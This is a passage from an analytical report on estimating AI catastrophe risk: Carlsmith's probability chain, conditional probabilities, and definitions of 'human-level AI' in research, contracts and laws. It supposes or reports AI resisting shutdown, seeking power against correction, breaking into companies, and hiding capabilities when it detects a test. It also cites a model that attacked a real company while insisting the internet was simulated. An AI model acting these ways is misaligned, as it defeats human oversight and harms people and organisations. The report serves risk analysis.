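The size of the risk depends on which steps we take for granted. The overall estimate is about 5%. It rises to 8% if we assume the systems become possible, and to about 25% if we also assume that companies have strong incentives to build them and that safe versions are much harder to make. The 5% and 25% figures come from the same table and don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions.

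Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate steps. His 65% for the first step now looks too low, since AI agents already plan, break into computer systems and prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Raising that step to 95% and keeping the others the same would bring his original overall estimate to about 7.5%.

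### Whether long chains make the risk look too small

Splitting an argument into many steps can make its conclusion look less likely than it is, because people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. An author can therefore make almost any conclusion look unlikely by adding steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one version of this problem the multiple stage fallacy.

People also find it hard to imagine fully what they would believe if the earlier steps had come true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that making AI safe is hard. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% probability, and if it is easy, each has a 10% probability. Each step considered separately has a probability of 50%, and somebody who multiplied these figures would get 12.5%. The right answer is

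$$0.5\times0.9^3+0.5\times0.1^3\approx 36.5\%.$$

The first answer is too low because the steps are not independent. If the first disaster-prone step happens, safety is probably hard, which makes the second step much more than 50% likely.

Carlsmith acknowledged these dangers and tried a version with three steps, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, though he admitted this was a weak test because he was used to thinking about the original six steps. He also pointed out that disaster could happen even if one of his steps failed, and said he would add a percentage point or two for this.

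Using fewer steps can cause the opposite mistake, because somebody who asks only "Will AI take over?" may forget how many separate things have to go wrong. The example of hard and easy worlds also shows that multiplying the probabilities causes no error if each one takes account of the earlier steps. So the objection gives us a reason to check Carlsmith's later figures, which he intended to be conditional, but it doesn't show that they are too low.

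### A serious accident and a catastrophe

Carlsmith's fourth step is the first to involve a disaster, which he sets at a trillion dollars of damage. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and more than the cost of Chernobyl, which he put at roughly $770 billion. It is far less than Covid-19's cost to the United States, which one estimate puts at $16 trillion. His figures imply a 14% chance that AI will do this much damage by seeking power, compared with 5% for an existential catastrophe.

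The 14% estimate leaves out harm from ignorance, side effects and shared mistakes, so the chance of an AI accident on this scale from any cause must be at least that high. The chance of a much smaller accident, such as a blackout that cost a billion dollars, must be higher still.

Carlsmith gave catastrophe a separate explanation because a faulty system that isn't seeking power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't try to stop people from correcting it. He found it hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain such a system before it threatened everybody. An AI that works to keep and increase its power doesn't have these limits.

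Serious accidents might make a catastrophe less likely. Carlsmith expected early failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries. But this works only if people fix the cause of the accidents. If they only patch each failure, or if AI improves so fast that a large failure soon follows a small one, early accidents would be a sign of worse ones to come.

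Many public estimates don't make clear which outcome they concern. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe, depending on who is estimating it. A future in which people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines would count as permanent disempowerment but not as extinction.

The definition of "human-level" matters when a risk estimate is conditional on it, as in "if we build human-level AI, there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone". We can understand a forecast that names an outcome and a period without knowing the definition. For example, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a departing Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next ten years at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human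 extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports a less specific warning from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano is well informed and his warning is serious, but "meaningful" could be 2% or 30%.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

We could avoid the confusion over "human-level" by no longer using the term. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* argues that the phrase encourages several mistakes. People dismiss an AI that explains jokes well because it can't invent a new salsa recipe, or one that plays the board game Diplomacy well because it loses to the best players. Neither weakness makes an AI safe. The phrase may also suggest that the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious, although an AI could damage a power grid without being conscious.

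The alternative is to name the danger and ask what an AI would need in order to cause it:

- Blackouts. The AI needs control of the equipment. Its general ability matters much less, since a simple program can overload a power line.
- Break-ins. It needs to get past the defences of the systems it can reach. Models did this to real companies in 2026, while failing to meet the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.
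- Resistance to shutdown. It needs to know that a shutdown is coming, have some means of preventing it, and remember its plan for long enough to carry it out. Developers might supply the memory by adding a system for saving notes, without improving the model at all.
- Runaway improvement. It needs to make AI research much faster, which doesn't require it to do all of the research.

We can make the last of these more exact. Suppose AI does a fraction $f$ of research work $k$ times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

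$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}.$$

If AI does 90% of research work 100 times as fast as people do, research speeds up about ninefold. That could change the world even though the AI can't do the remaining tenth. But that tenth would limit the speed-up to tenfold however fast the AI became, so an AI that could do all of the work might be much more dangerous than one that could do nearly all of it.

An AI can also reach a dangerous level of capability without the skills that people would use to reach it. The first chess programs to beat the world champion probably had worse intuition about the game than he did, but they made up for it by examining vast numbers of moves. Similarly, an AI with poor judgement about which research ideas are promising might succeed by trying thousands of them. An AI's lack of a human ability is therefore reassuring only if the AI needs that ability to do harm and can't replace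 it with something else.

Holden Karnofsky proposed the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition doesn't compare AI with humans. But Carlsmith objects that it defines AI by its effects, which are what we are trying to predict. An AI that disempowered everyone would be transformative by definition, so we would learn nothing by asking whether transformative AI could do that. The term is more useful for asking when the world will change than for asking which machines are safe to use.

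Google DeepMind's 99th-percentile standard is a compromise that gives engineers something fairly definite to prepare for. But it is a general standard, and a system could do serious damage before meeting it. Carlsmith doubts that any threshold of ability is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He set his own low to include most dangerous systems, even though that meant including some harmless ones.

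A good practical reason to keep the phrase "human-level" is that it is familiar and most people understand roughly what it means, whereas most people would soon stop following a public debate about separate thresholds for hacking, persuasion and memory. A commenter on *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* thought the phrase was still useful for discussing hypothetical systems that are neither obviously better nor obviously worse than people overall, even if nobody ever builds one. Another took it to mean the ability of an average person. The post's author replied that being cleverer than half of humanity is no more of a turning point for risk than having an IQ of 95 or 126.

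Specific thresholds are also limited, because people can set them only for dangers they have thought of. Anthropic tested its models for years before finding that one would attack a real company while insisting that the internet was simulated. A vague worry about "human-level AI" might prompt someone to look for such surprises. "Human-level" seems fine as the name of a topic, but estimating a probability requires a more exact definition.

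### How four definitions affect the argument

This report opened with a five-step argument for unintended harm. The table shows whether each of four definitions of "human-level" supports each step, weakens it or leaves it open. The ratings are for a single system unless noted otherwise.

| Step | Typical adult (Legg) | 99th percentile of skilled adults (Google DeepMind) | Better and cheaper than workers at every task (Grace and colleagues) | Capable, planning and strategically aware (Carlsmith) |
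|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People build it and give it real tasks | Supports: companies already sell agents that do some of this | Open: it might cost too much | Supports: employers would save money | Open: simpler tools might be enough |
| 2. Its objective is imperfect | Open | Open | Open | Open, though it must have objectives |
| 3. Understanding people doesn't correct the objective | Open | Open | Open: it can interpret people well but may not care | Open: it knows people would object but may not care |
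| 4. Its ability makes errors matter | Weakens: it has about one person's power | Supports: no person has so many expert skills | Supports: it is cheap enough to run in huge numbers | Supports: it has the skills that bring power |
| 5. People don't catch the harm in time | Weakens: supervisors can follow its work | Open: teams of experts might keep up | Supports: it is better than any human supervisor | Supports: it can foresee attempts to stop it |

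None of the four definitions settles the second or third step, because those steps depend on what a system's training has led it to aim for, and the definitions mainly describe what it can do. Proving that an AI is human-level by any of these standards therefore shows very little about whether it will behave well.

The definitions differ most on the last two steps, but some of those differences would disappear in practice. An AI as intelligent as a typical adult could still do great harm if a company ran 200,000 copies of it too fast for anyone to check their work. Conversely, supervisors with AI tools might keep up with a system that no unaided person could follow.

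A more demanding definition also doesn't make the whole argument stronger, because it adds no new evidence about AI. Carlsmith's systems are dangerous partly because he chose properties that would make them dangerous. This makes the later steps of his argument easier to believe once such a system exists, but leaves more room for doubt about whether people will build one.

### Proving a step for one AI and using it for another

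It is easy to build a bad argument by choosing whichever definition in the table best suits each step. For example, someone might argue that human-level AI is nearly here because companies already sell agents that can do some of a typical adult's work, and then that nobody will be able to control it because human-level AI is better than any supervisor. Each claim may be true of some AI, but the two claims are about different AIs.

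Here is what this can do to an estimate, with invented numbers.

| | Chance that people build it by 2035 | Chance that it causes a catastrophe if they do | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI like a typical adult | 95% | 2% | 1.9% |
| AI better than people at everything | 30% | 40% | 12% |

Someone who multiplies the 95% from the first row by the 40% from the second gets 38%, more than three times the highest figure that either definition supports. A sceptic who multiplies the 30% by the 2% gets 0.6%, less than a third of the lowest. Both calculations use the right formula for a chain of steps, but they're wrong because the second probability isn't conditional on the event in the first.

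Müller and Cannon claimed that the argument from superintelligence similarly shifts between two senses of "intelligence". The shift is easier to miss with "human-level" because the definitions overlap and a system that meets one may meet another within a few years. An AI that is like a typical adult in 2028 might be better than people at everything by 2033. An argument that connects the two has to include that development as a step with its own probability.

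AI agents are clearly not human-level if that means doing any job a person can do, but some have already broken into companies. Sceptics often make their own version of the mistake by concluding that agents can't do the kind of harm people expect from human-level AI because they don't meet this definition.

### Contracts and laws that need a definition

For several years, a lot of money depended on what "AGI" meant. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in return for rights to sell its technology, but a clause in their partnership would end those rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording over time.

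The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" may suit a mission statement, but it is so vague that two companies could argue over it for years. A 2023 agreement used a financial test instead, according to documents reported by The Information in December 2024. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

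An accountant can apply that test, but it measures profit rather than intelligence. A useful program with little intelligence might pass if it sold widely enough, while a brilliant scientific AI would fail if it cost more to run than it earned. It would also be a poor test of danger, since an unprofitable AI can still cause a blackout.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a panel of independent experts to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, but the experts would still have to decide what AGI was. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", subject to a total cap. These terms replace a definition with dates, which are much harder to dispute, and Willison reads them as the end of the AGI clause.

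OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that the company's agreement with Microsoft no longer depended on AGI, and called AGI more of a spiritual concept, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). At about the same time, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it had come 80% of the way.

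Lawmakers have mostly avoided defining "human-level" by using other measures. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Karnofsky used an estimate of $10^{30}$ operations for training human-level AI, so both laws can apply before AI is human-level in his sense.

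Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. It becomes less accurate as a measure of ability as developers learn to train equally good models with less. Revenue is a way to identify which companies can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of what their systems might do. A test of ability would measure the danger most directly, but developers can run it only after building the model, and a model that detects the test may hide what it can do.

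California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident with one of a few listed causes, such as an AI evading its developer's control. The financial threshold in Carlsmith's fourth step is a thousand times higher, so the same AI could be very likely to cause a catastrophe under SB 53's definition but very unlikely to cause one under his.

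The AI Act also classifies some systems by their use. It treats an AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk, regardless of what else it can do. This covers the power company's AI that overloads a line by mistake better than any definition of human-level AI does, because an AI only has to control the line to make that mistake.
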